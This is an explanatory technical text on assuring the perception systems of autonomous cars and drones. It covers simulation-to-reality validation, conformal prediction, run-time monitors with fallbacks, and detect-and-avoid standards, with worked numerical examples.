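They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that was trained on nearly 180,000 real camera images and steered directly from the camera. The other used a depth sensor, which the researchers call lidar, and planned a path around any cluster of nearby points, which it found with a method that was not learned. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

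| System and track | Pure simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 each | 0 of 5 each | 0 of 5 each | 0 of 5 each |
| Camera, obstacles in and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, obstacles in and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
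| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation produced failures at the bend that the real car did not have, and none of the failures that the real car had in the unfamiliar room. Its paths were also farther from the real ones than the mixed-reality paths were. The researchers measured this with the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the widest separation between two paths when both are followed from start to finish. For the camera system at the bend, where the track was 4 m across, the simulated path was 3.25 m from the real one and the mixed-reality path was 0.30 m away. For the lidar system, the distances were 1.37 m and 0.84 m.

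The sensor data differed in much the same way. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated camera images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93, partly because most of a mixed-reality image is real. Simulated lidar points were about 11 cm from the real ones on average, compared with 4 cm in mixed reality.

Given the same throttle commands, the simulated car also travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns were 45% too tight. But these errors mattered less than perception. When the researchers gave the lidar system's planner the true obstacle positions, all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded, and the distance between the real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. This is probably because the controller can use feedback on the car's position to correct a bad turn, but it cannot steer around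 an obstacle that perception has missed.

Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%, so the identical counts in mixed reality and the real test don't show that the rates are equal. The collisions also happened at the same place, which is better evidence that the two tests agree. The obstacles stood still, so the experiment did not test reactions of other road users. It also did not test differences in onboard computing time, because the researchers ran all the driving software on one workstation to keep delays similar. The researchers also note that their simple simulator may have exaggerated the gap.

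### Pairing real runs with simulated ones

Engineers can check the simulator for a full-size car or a drone in a similar way, by making a simulated copy of each real run:

1. Operate the real vehicle in conditions drawn at random from its operational design domain, and record the ground truth. Don't use these runs to build or tune the simulator.
2. Recreate each run with the same surroundings, light, starting speed and other traffic.
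3. Move the simulated vehicle along the recorded path and run the perception module on the simulated sensor data. Compare its errors with those on the real data, separately for each distance band and each kind of weather and light. Include the length of misses and the direction of position errors.
4. Send the recorded commands to the vehicle model and compare the motion.
5. Let the software control the simulated vehicle. Compare delays, paths and the smallest gap to any obstacle, and count the runs that passed in one world and failed in the other.
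6. Carry the remaining difference into the safety estimate.

Steps 3 and 4 test perception and dynamics separately. If the simulation matches the real runs in both steps but the paths in step 5 differ, the cause may be timing, the behaviour of other traffic, or small errors that build up through feedback. Engineers should also repeat some real runs, because two real runs never match exactly, and a simulator cannot be expected to match a real run more closely than another real run does.

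In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of disagreement in step 5. Passing in simulation but failing in reality is the more dangerous kind, and a single agreement rate would not show how often it occurs.

### Carrying the difference into the safety estimate

For an average, such as the mean gap that a car leaves when it stops, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a few matched pairs with many extra simulated runs:

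estimate = F + β·(G_extra − G_paired)

F is the average real result in the pairs, G_paired is the average simulated result in the same pairs, and G_extra is the average result in the extra simulated runs. The factor β is larger when real and simulated results rise and fall together.

Suppose engineers have 100 pairs of real and simulated runs of the braking car, with an average gap of 14.0 m in reality and 15.0 m in simulation. Another 900 simulated runs average 14.5 m, which suggests that the 100 paired runs were slightly easier than usual. If the real and simulated gaps have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, the best β is 0.9 × 900/1,000 = 0.81. The estimate is 14.0 + 0.81 × (14.5 − 15.0) = 13.6 m. Its variance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.27 times that of the 100 real runs alone, so it is as precise as an average of about 370 real runs. If the simulator made every gap 1 m too long, subtracting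 one simulated average from the other would remove that error.

Luo and colleagues tried this on real driving at intersections, with 138 pairs of real and simulated runs and 781 extra simulated runs. The variance of the estimated closest distance to another vehicle fell by 82.9%, and they calculate that real driving alone would have needed 807 runs for the same precision. With a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulation and reality was only 0.07, and the extra simulated runs were almost useless.

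The method estimates averages, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, and a good average gap is compatible with occasional crashes. A simple bound does apply to crashes. Call the simulated gap minus the real gap the shortfall. The real car can only crash if the simulated gap was small or the shortfall was large, so for any distance c:

P(real crash) ≤ P(simulated gap ≤ c) + P(shortfall > c)

Suppose the largest shortfall in 300 random pairs is 2 m. The previous section's calculation for runs without a failure then gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs have a larger shortfall. The car never crashes in 10,000 random simulated runs, but it stops within 2 m of the obstacle in 40 of them, so the 95% upper limit on the probability of such a stop is 0.52%. Adding the two limits gives a crash probability of at most about 1.5%, with at least 90% confidence because each limit has a 5% chance of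 being wrong.

The simulation alone would have supported a bound of 0.03%, 50 times lower than 1.5%. More simulated runs would hardly help, because most of the 1.5% comes from having so few pairs. With 3,000 pairs and the same largest shortfall, the bound would be 0.6%. A bound of one in a million would take about three million pairs, so any claim at that level from simulation depends on an assumption about differences between simulation and reality that are too rare for engineers to have observed.

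### Scenes rebuilt from driving logs

Step 2 requires a simulated copy of a real place, which engineers increasingly build from the vehicle's recordings. They represent the fixed surroundings as Gaussian splats or a neural radiance field, the scene models described earlier, and render camera images from them. Moving objects need separate models so that they can take new paths.

These images are most faithful near the recorded path. If the simulated car moves into the next lane, its camera view includes surfaces that the original camera never recorded, and the images become blurred or show gaps and ghost objects. Other vehicles cause the same problem, since a log may show a car only from behind. *RECAST* (2026) generates a complete vehicle from one recorded image. It tests this method in nine scenes from Waymo's public driving data, each with one generated vehicle and all other moving objects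 removed. The generated front of a car may look plausible, but if the log shows only the rear, there is no recorded image to check it against.

### Scenes generated by a world model

A generative world model creates the video instead of rendering a stored scene. OmniDreams, from the chip company NVIDIA, starts from one real image and generates a few frames at a time, using its earlier frames, a text description of the weather and light, and the positions of lanes and road users from a simulator. Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, trained it on about 21,000 hours of driving.

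The researchers compared OmniDreams with NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction-based simulator, by running four driving systems through 501 scenes of 20 seconds each. Three of the systems were versions of Alpamayo-1.5 with different numbers of cameras. The four systems ranked in the same order in both simulators by collisions and departures from the road. The researchers then replayed the paths in both simulators and scored how closely the videos resembled real ones in general appearance and motion. The scores were comparable near the recorded path. Further away, NuRec's scores became much worse, while OmniDreams' scores changed far less.

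This is good evidence that generated video still looks real when the car leaves the recorded path. It is weaker evidence that the video is accurate, because a generated street can score well with a kerb in the wrong place. The driving comparison does not establish accuracy either, because it counted incidents only within 4 m of the recorded path and used another simulator as its reference instead of real drives.

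The generated video became less realistic over time, with its error score rising from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. OmniDreams produced better images than NuRec, but it generates frames in batches, so the driving systems in that comparison made a new plan only every 0.53 s. Alpamayo-1.5 is normally tested with a new plan every 0.1 s. At 20 m/s, a car travels almost 11 m in 0.53 s.

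Engineers can check how well either kind of simulator works away from the recorded path by driving the same street again in another lane. They build the scene from the first drive only, then simulate images from the camera positions of the second drive and compare the perception module's errors on these with its errors on the real images.

### What regulators require

In many countries, an authority has to approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it, a process called type approval. In June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted an international regulation for fully driverless systems, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. The draft also applied the credibility requirement to track and road tests, according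 to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

Authorities may also use simulation for their own confirmatory tests. According to a European Commission note of April 2026 on the draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), these tests are expected to stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. A simulator checked only for dry daylight conditions would therefore be a poor basis for approving a car to drive in snow.

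The European Union's 2022 regulation on automated driving calls for an assessment of the simulation tools' capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain in their review that UNECE's earlier guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the compared scenarios. They add that the virtual-testing protocol of Euro NCAP, a European consumer safety programme, permits idealised perception within its specified procedure, so a good result does not show that the car's own perception is reliable.

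## Detecting perception failures in operation and falling back safely

Even a thoroughly tested vehicle will eventually encounter conditions that its tests left out. Engineers therefore add a run-time monitor, which is software that checks during operation whether perception has failed. When the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle switches to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as a controlled stop.

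Perception failures are hard to detect in everyday driving mainly because ground truth is unavailable. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusual image or two sensors that disagree, so it can raise false alarms and miss failures.

### Signs of failure

An unfamiliar-input detector compares each new image with the network's training images. One common method measures the distance between the values that the network's inner layers produce for the new image and those they produce for the training images. Engineers set the alarm threshold using familiar images held back from training, for instance so that 99% of them have distances below it. The TaxiNet check described earlier also examined values inside the network, but looked for patterns that accompany errors.

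The network's own confidence is easier to obtain. However, *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, warns that uncertainty estimates become less reliable when the data differ from the training data, which is when a check is most needed.

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) points out that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so engineers have to assure a second network to trust the first. Errors on familiar-looking images are even harder to detect, because nobody anticipated them. In the braking simulations described earlier, AlexNet missed a vehicle standing between two lanes, although neither the road nor the vehicle was unusual.

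Consistency checks compare estimates with one another. If a car travelling at 20 m/s detects a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead, a frame taken 0.1 s later should place it at about 38 m. If the later frame places it at 46 m or doesn't detect it, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. Radar can provide a similar check on a camera. In the Tempe crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times in the seconds before it registered an emergency, and a monitor could have treated those changes as a warning.

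Checks for consistency over time detect sudden errors but not steady ones. A network that never detects an obstacle passes these checks, and so does one that always places the car 0.20 m too far to the right. A second sensor might reveal such an error, but disagreement between the sensors doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

Engineers can also monitor the operational design domain. Fenn and colleagues describe using a separate sensor to detect conditions known to degrade the network, such as low light for a network trained in good visibility. Engineers need to know what those conditions are and may need to check them in combination, as with brightness and sun angle in the aircraft-landing study.

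### Conformal prediction

Besides raising an alarm, conformal prediction surrounds each estimate with a region that contains the true value with a chosen probability. The controller can then allow for every value in that region.

Engineers first collect K labelled examples that the network has not trained on, and give each a score, such as the size of the error. They sort the scores from smallest to largest, U₁ to U_K. For a permitted failure probability ε, the size of the region is

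q = U_p, where p = (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

If p is greater than K, there are too few examples and q is infinite. With 999 images and ε = 0.01, p is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.35 m, the region extends 0.35 m on either side of the estimate. With only 50 images, p is 51, so no finite region is possible.

The method assumes that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and in at least 990 of them it is no larger than q. The guarantee requires no other assumption about the network or its errors. But daytime images are not exchangeable with nighttime images, so a region calibrated only on daytime driving has no guarantee at night.

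The 99% is also an average over possible calibration sets and over operating conditions. An unlucky calibration set gives lower coverage. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a formula that allows for this. With 999 calibration examples, it gives 95% confidence that the true coverage is at least 98.4%. Coverage can also vary between conditions. If a tenth of frames are foggy, the regions could contain the truth in every clear frame but only 90% of foggy ones and still meet the 99% target.

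### From single frames to whole drives

A 99% guarantee per frame is weak for a moving vehicle. At 10 frames a second, a minute of driving contains 600 frames, so on average six fall outside their regions. If failures were independent, only about one minute in 400 would be free of them. In practice they cluster, so more minutes are free of failures, but the others contain long runs of errors.

To reach 99% for the whole minute, engineers could lower ε for each frame to 0.01/600, but the formula then requires at least 59,999 exchangeable calibration frames. Consecutive frames from the same drive do not qualify because they resemble one another.

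A better method calibrates on whole drives and scores each by its largest error. With 199 recorded one-minute drives and ε = 0.01, p is 198, so q is the second-largest of the 199 scores. If q is 0.9 m, all 600 estimates in a new one-minute drive lie within 0.9 m of the truth with probability at least 99%. The drives must be exchangeable with one another, but, as *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) explains, errors within a drive may be correlated. The drawback is that the region is wider, because it must cover the largest error in almost every drive.

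### When the controller changes the data

A new controller that uses the regions can invalidate them by changing what the camera sees, as can happen with perception contracts. For example, a controller that keeps the whole region clear of obstacles passes them at a greater distance than the one engineers used for calibration, and the perception errors may be larger at that distance.

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem for a robot walking through rooms full of chairs. A pretrained network draws boxes around the obstacles. Each calibration room's score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover every obstacle from every robot position in a fixed set. Because the score uses the worst position, the guarantee does not depend on the robot's route among those positions.

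In 100 new simulated rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below the chosen limit at every level tested. A version that averaged errors over positions exceeded its limit every time. The method applies only to stationary surroundings, and the new rooms must resemble the calibration rooms. Fenn and colleagues also note that a similar method for cars, which enlarges the boxes around detected objects, doesn't help when the detector misses an object and draws no box.

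Other road users make the problem worse because they react to the controller. Binny and Dixit simulated three vehicles that predicted one another's paths and kept clear of conformal regions around the predictions. At most 10% of true positions were supposed to fall outside the regions, but 40.4% did after a single calibration. Recalibrating four times, each time with data from the latest controller, reduced the figure to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor. The study tested predictions of movement rather than estimates from a camera, but the feedback works in the same way.

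The change can also leave the regions much larger than necessary. With two vehicles, only one of which used the regions, 0.3% of positions fell outside them against a target of 15%, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. Binny and Dixit prove that recalibration settles if a change in the data leads to a smaller change in the next round. This resembles the condition S·Φ < 1 in the proof for linear vehicles. In the three-vehicle test without retraining, the regions began to change again when the researchers ran more than four rounds.

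If engineers can bound the change in advance, they can enlarge the regions to allow for it. For example, if no event's probability differs by more than two percentage points between calibration and use, a 99% region still contains the truth at least 97% of the time. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies this method to monitoring. But *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) observes that such changes are hard to measure, which has limited the use of these methods in practice, especially with high-dimensional data, which include camera images.

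### Acting safely when the state is uncertain

A shield is software that blocks actions it considers unsafe. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, from June 2025, combines a shield with conformal prediction. For each image, the network returns a set of possible states, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. If an aircraft may be at the centre of the taxiway or slightly left of it, going straight on may be safe in both cases. If it may be far left or far right, there may be no action that is safe in both cases, and the aircraft is then "stuck".

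The researchers tested this on a simulated wheeled robot instead of the aircraft, using 15 combinations of position and heading. They counted an action as safe in a state if the best possible later actions would keep the probability of failure over the next five steps below a chosen limit. They used PRISM to calculate the results for runs of up to 30 steps.

Raising the conformal guarantee from 95% to 99% or 99.5% reduced the probability of failure but made the robot get stuck more often, because larger sets of possible states leave fewer actions that are safe in all of them. At 95%, the shielded robot could complete its run more often than one whose shield relied on a single estimate, but at the higher levels it often did worse because it got stuck. Getting stuck can serve as an alarm that triggers a fallback, but the study did not include a fallback.

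The study does not prove that the shielded robot is safe overall. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but the shield changes which positions the robot visits. The researchers suggest recalibrating in rounds but leave this to future work. Even for perfect perception, their bound on failure over n steps is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, where λ is the limit for each action. With λ = 0.1 and n = 30, the bound is 96%, which is almost no guarantee.

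Another way to find the possible states is to reverse a perception contract. A contract M(s) lists the estimates that perception may return in state s. Its reverse lists every true state consistent with an estimate ŝ:

M⁻¹(ŝ) = all states s for which ŝ is in M(s)

The lane-keeping contract worked out earlier was M(y) = [0.8y − 0.3, 0.8y + 0.3]. If the network estimates that the car is 0.5 m left of centre, the true position must lie between 0.25 m and 1.0 m left of centre. The controller then steers as if the car were at the riskiest of these positions, 1.0 m, which is the edge of its safe set.

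Choosing a command that is safe in the riskiest possible state is safe overall if the set of possible states includes the true one and any command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. Braking meets the second condition, since braking hard enough for a gap of 20 m is also enough for 30 m. Steering meets it only when the possible states are on the same side of the lane. If the car could be near either edge, steering away from one moves it towards the other.

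Miao and colleagues applied this method to the 45 cruise-control scenarios in which neural perception had made the car unsafe. They trained a Bayesian neural network on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. Such a network can return different answers for the same input, so they queried it repeatedly for each estimate and treated the answers as the set of possible states. The controller then acted on the state closest to danger, judged by the car's heading and its distances from the lane edge and the vehicle ahead.

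In the 33 scenarios that the correction made safe, the car took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception, so it did not stay safe merely by almost stopping. In the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the set sometimes did not contain the true state, which violates the proof's main assumption. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

Of the 12 failures, nine involved one steering controller, three involved a second, and none involved the third. The perception software and the reversed contract were the same for all three controllers, so the contract's accuracy probably depended on where each controller steered the car.

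Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested the idea on a real quadcopter. It had to find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors within a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. If the set of possible pad positions was too large to fit in the box, the drone moved and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials, compared with one in ten when it relied on the first estimate.

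Conventional software recognised a printed marker on the pad. Most of the error came from a delay between the camera and the positioning system. When the researchers increased that delay, the true position lay outside the set in 11.05% of cases, up from 0.19%. A reversed contract can therefore fail when a camera setting changes, even if the scene and the image-recognition software stay the same.

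### A trusted controller in reserve

A separate controller can take over when the main one is no longer reliable, an arrangement aviation engineers call run-time assurance. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces it to the Simplex architecture of 1998, in which a simple, thoroughly checked controller backs up a more capable one that engineers can't fully verify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks.

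The standards organisation ASTM published its first standard for run-time assurance in 2017. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has the number F3269-21. Its authors wrote it for uncrewed aircraft, but its parts are easy to identify in the braking car:

| Part in F3269 | Task | In the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | normal operation | neural perception and planner |
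| Input manager | checks data before the trusted parts use them | compares radar with wheel speed |
| Safety monitor | decides when to switch | tracks how much road is confirmed clear |
| Switch | passes on exactly one source of commands | selects planner or emergency brake |
| Recovery function | keeps the vehicle safe | brakes in a straight line |

The recovery function is the fallback, and it may use only data that the input manager has checked. For example, a car that can no longer use its camera cannot safely pull over if it needs the camera to find the hard shoulder.

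Engineers must also calculate where the protection works. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the conditions in which each fallback is safe, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor works, the covered conditions are

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

where ∪ means "or" and ∩ means "and". If a drone's only fallback is to land, which is safe over fields, and its only monitor works by day, then it may fly over fields by day. Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor must be able to trigger a fallback that suits the situation, which the formula alone does not ensure.

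Run-time assurance already works in fighter aircraft. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with an automatic system that takes control from the pilot when a crash into the ground is imminent. The pilot is the complex function in this system. The monitor compares the aircraft's motion with the terrain, a check that doesn't depend on the pilot's judgement. A monitor for learned perception has a harder task, because it must detect whether the network has missed an obstacle that isn't on any map.

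Fenn and colleagues doubt that engineers can meet the formal conditions for supervising a learned function with a monitor and fallback. Aviation grades development rigour from A, the strictest, to E. Even if the monitor and fallback are developed to level A, current practice requires at least level C for the function they supervise. The monitor must also detect every failure of that function in all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues consider the last condition achievable in principle but are unsure about the other two.

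### Deriving the moment to switch

F3269 distinguishes the limit the vehicle must never cross from an earlier threshold at which the monitor switches to the fallback. The distance between them must allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

In the braking example, the unsafe limit is a collision. The monitor doesn't know where a missed obstacle is, so it has to assume that one could stand just beyond the road that perception last confirmed as clear. Let g be the length of that road, v the car's speed and b its braking. The detection delay t_d runs from the failure to the alarm, and t_s is the time the system needs to switch and apply the brakes. The car stops in time if

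v·(t_d + t_s) + v²/(2b) ≤ g

Dividing by v turns the distances into times:

t_d + t_s + v/(2b) ≤ g/v

The left side contains the detection delay and the time the fallback needs, and the right side is the remaining margin. The term v/(2b) is half the stopping time, because a braking car covers half the distance it would have covered in that time without braking.

With g = 50 m, v = 20 m/s, b = 8 m/s² and t_s = 0.3 s, the margin is 2.5 s and the fallback needs 1.55 s, which leaves 0.95 s to detect the failure. The monitor can subtract 2 m from the clear road for each frame without a trusted confirmation and trigger braking when 31 m remain.

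Braking at a gentler 4 m/s² would need 2.8 s, more than the whole margin, so no monitor could detect the failure in time. If fog cuts the confirmed road to 30 m and detection takes 0.5 s, the car is safe with full braking only below about 16.4 m/s (37 mph), so it must slow down before perception fails.

The calculation assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes act. If a faulty planner instead accelerates the car at 2 m/s² for 0.8 s, the distance it needs to stop from 20 m/s rises from 41 m to 45.8 m. The calculation also assumes that the last confirmation was correct and that nothing enters the clear road afterwards, so a pedestrian stepping out requires a larger margin.

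### False alarms

An unfamiliar-input detector with the 99% threshold above raises an alarm on one familiar frame in a hundred. At 10 frames a second, that averages six false alarms a minute. If each one caused an emergency stop, the car would be unusable and dangerous to the traffic behind it. If one stop in 10,000 led to a rear-end crash, even one false stop an hour would cause a collision every 10,000 hours on average.

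Waiting for five alarms in a row filters out isolated ones but adds 0.4 s to the detection delay, almost half of the 0.95 s available. It helps less when false alarms persist, as they might throughout a tunnel. Uber's system used a similar filter before the Tempe crash, suppressing braking for one second and using up time the car needed.

F3269 recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between the planner and the fallback. For example, the monitor might return control to the planner only after several seconds of normal operation. Engineers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence, so that one alarm slows the car and several stop it. Slowing down reduces the stopping distance, which gives the monitor more time to decide.

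### Faults shared by monitor and perception

A monitor is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the perception module. Suppose perception fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of failures. If the two fail independently, an undetected failure occurs once in 100,000 hours. But if a tenth of perception failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as a low sun shining into a camera they share, and the monitor misses 1% of the rest, an undetected failure occurs about once in 9,200 hours. Reducing that 1% to 0.1% would improve this only to about once in 9,900 hours.

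Three identical copies of a network make the same mistake when given the same image, so a majority vote among them cannot correct it. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where faults shared by identical copies of software are the main concern and engineers defend against them by using different designs. A vehicle could similarly use a monitor based on radar and conventional software to check a neural network that uses a camera.

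Whether a monitor should have its own sensor depends on which is more likely to fail, the main system's sensor or its network. A monitor that uses the same camera as the main system cannot detect an obstacle that the camera failed to record, but one with poor sensors of its own may miss failures or raise more false alarms. Fenn and colleagues report another research group's view that monitors should use the main system's data because the main system will always have better sensors than its monitor.

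Engineers can measure the overlap by running the monitor on recorded perception failures. If it detects all 300 failures in a random sample, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of failures of that kind. They need a reference, such as a surveyed track or a better sensor, to find these failures, so the sample will leave out any failure that the reference also misses.

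## Assuring perception on small drones

A fixed-wing drone can't stop when its cameras become unreliable, as a car usually can, because its wings produce lift only while it moves forward. It can circle, but at 30 m/s and a 45° bank the circle is about 180 m across, and the drone needs clear air all the way round.

A drone with rotors can hover for as long as its battery lasts. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off vertically and cruises like a plane. It flies at about 67 mph and delivers up to 7.5 miles from its launch point, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). At that range, the flight home takes 6.7 minutes. If such a drone reaches the customer with enough charge for four minutes of hovering, and cruising takes half as much power as hovering, the flight home uses the equivalent of 3.4 minutes of hovering. That leaves less than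 40 seconds for a second look at a doubtful delivery site.

Weight limits the drone's sensors too. For a given set of rotors, the power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5. A 300 g lidar on a 6 kg drone adds 5% to the weight and 7.6% to the hovering power, which cuts hovering time by about 7%, not counting the power the lidar itself uses. An independent second sensor, which would make a good monitor in a car, therefore shortens a drone's flight.

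### Wires and back gardens

Low-flying drones also meet obstacles that cars rarely do, such as overhead cables. At 20 m, a cable 1 cm thick is one pixel wide in a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 90° view. A lidar with beams 0.2° apart leaves gaps of 7 cm at that distance, so the cable can fall between two beams. A one-pixel-wide cable stretching across a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel image covers 0.03% of it, so a network that labels every cable pixel as background can still score 99.97% on pixel accuracy.

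The drone has to judge a delivery site from above, where an overhead cable blends into the background and a slope can look flat. The landing proofs described earlier used known points on a runway, but a customer's garden has no such points and may contain new obstacles, such as a trampoline.

### Detect and avoid

In a conventional aircraft, the pilot looks out for other traffic. A drone flying out of its operator's sight needs a detect-and-avoid system, which notices other aircraft and manoeuvres to stay clear of them. Engineers can state the requirement for the whole loop, as a limit on the risk ratio:

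risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

Both probabilities refer to the same set of encounters. A ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every near collision, and a ratio above 1 means that it causes more than it prevents.

ASTM's detect-and-avoid performance standard, F3442, uses this measure for drones up to 25 feet across that fly slower than 100 knots. A near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The 2020 edition caps the risk ratio at 0.18 when the other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio and 0.30 when it doesn't. A second pair of limits, 0.40 and 0.50, applies to entering a larger zone of 2,000 by 250 feet around the other aircraft. The standard lets designers choose cameras, radar or microphones.

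To meet such a limit, the drone must detect the other aircraft far enough away. If v is the closing speed, t_d the time to detect and confirm the aircraft, t_m the time to manoeuvre, and r the horizontal near-collision distance, the required range is

R = v·(t_d + t_m) + r

Suppose the two aircraft are at the same height and the drone escapes by descending 30 m, or about 100 feet. It takes 2 s to confirm the detection, 1 s to start descending and 6 s to descend at 5 m/s. With r = 150 m, the results are:

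| Encounter | Closing speed | Time needed | Detection range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 30 m/s, light aircraft head-on at 60 m/s | 90 m/s | 9 s | 960 m |
| Hovering drone, same aircraft | 60 m/s | 9 s | 690 m |
| Drone at 30 m/s, faster aircraft head-on at 90 m/s | 120 m/s | 9 s | 1,230 m |
| As in the first row, but the drone descends at 10 m/s | 90 m/s | 6 s | 690 m |

A more agile drone can therefore use a weaker detector. At 960 m, a light aircraft with an 11 m wingspan is about 23 pixels wide in the camera described above, and its fuselage is about three pixels high. Its movement is also hard to detect. Two aircraft on a straight collision course keep the same bearing from each other, so the intruder stays at almost the same place in the image and grows slowly. A detector that misses it in one frame is likely to miss it in the next frames too.

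Suppose engineers simulate 10,000 encounters, of which 500 end in a near collision without the system. The network detects the aircraft in time in 75% of those 500, so 125 remain. The system also causes 15 new near collisions by manoeuvring when it should have flown straight on. The risk ratio is (125 + 15)/500 = 0.28, just inside the 0.30 limit. If the traffic is faster and the same network detects only 55% in time, the ratio rises to 0.48.

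These limits are much easier to test than a crash rate of one in a million. If the system causes no new near collisions, resolving nine independent encounters in a row is enough to show with 95% confidence that the ratio is below 0.30. But the encounters have to represent real traffic, and the ratio only measures risk relative to flying without the system. At a ratio of 0.28, a drone that would otherwise have a near collision every 100,000 hours still has one about every 360,000 hours.

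### Choosing the manoeuvre with ACAS sXu

ACAS sXu is the small-drone member of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Engineers examined one system in the family with adaptive stress testing. RTCA, a US organisation that writes avionics standards, published the ACAS sXu specification in 2022 as DO-396.

Engineers do most of the computation before the flight. They model an encounter as a series of steps in which the system chooses a manoeuvre and both aircraft then move partly at random. They assign a very large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each alert or change of direction. A program works backwards from the end of the encounter to calculate the expected total penalty for every manoeuvre in every state, and stores the results in tables.

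In flight, a tracker supplies several possible states with a probability for each. The system looks up the penalty for each manoeuvre in each state, averages the penalties weighted by probability, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest average. For example, there might be a 70% chance that the other aircraft will pass safely above and a 30% chance that it is level with the drone. Flying straight on has a penalty of 0 in the first case and 200 in the second, an average of 60. Descending has penalties of 20 and 25, an average of 21.5, so the drone descends.

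If the tracker is overconfident and assigns the safe case a probability of 95%, flying straight on carries a penalty of only 10, compared with 20.25 for descending, so the drone holds its course towards a possible collision even if the tables are correct. ACAS sXu doesn't interpret images, so a designer who feeds it from a camera must separately show that the network and tracker report their uncertainty accurately.

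### Training a detector to reduce risk

Most networks learn by reducing their average error. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) instead trained aircraft detectors to avoid the errors most likely to cause a near collision. Their method first replaces the network with a simple model of how often the network makes each error ε in each state s. It then calculates a risk ρ(s, ε), the harm that would follow from making that error now if later errors follow the model. Because the model may be wrong, designers can average over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%, instead of all outcomes.

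The first use of ρ is in the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ·ρ(s, ε)

where λ sets how much risk counts. Corso and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum that a motor must hold upright. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 makes the motor push in the right direction, while an estimate of 0 makes it do nothing. The ordinary loss treats these errors as equal, but the new one penalises the second more. On noisy images, the average time before the pendulum fell past its limit rose from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500.

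The second use is to decide which training images to generate. Each state gets a weight:

w(s) = highest ρ(s, ε) over all errors − ρ(s, 0)

If an intruder is three seconds away and a near collision is certain whether or not the network detects it, the weight is zero. At 12 seconds, the probability of a near collision might be 0.05 with a detection and 0.60 without, which gives a weight of 0.55. At 40 seconds, there is plenty of time to detect the intruder later, so the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.03, which gives a weight of 0.01. The method would then generate images of the 12-second state 55 times as often as images of the 40-second state.

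For the aircraft test, Corso and colleagues trained a baseline YOLOv5 detector on 10,000 simulated images, with intruders placed evenly across the camera's view. They trained three networks for each method and ran each detector through 1,000 simulated encounters. If the drone did nothing, every encounter led to a near collision, meaning the drone came within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically of the intruder.

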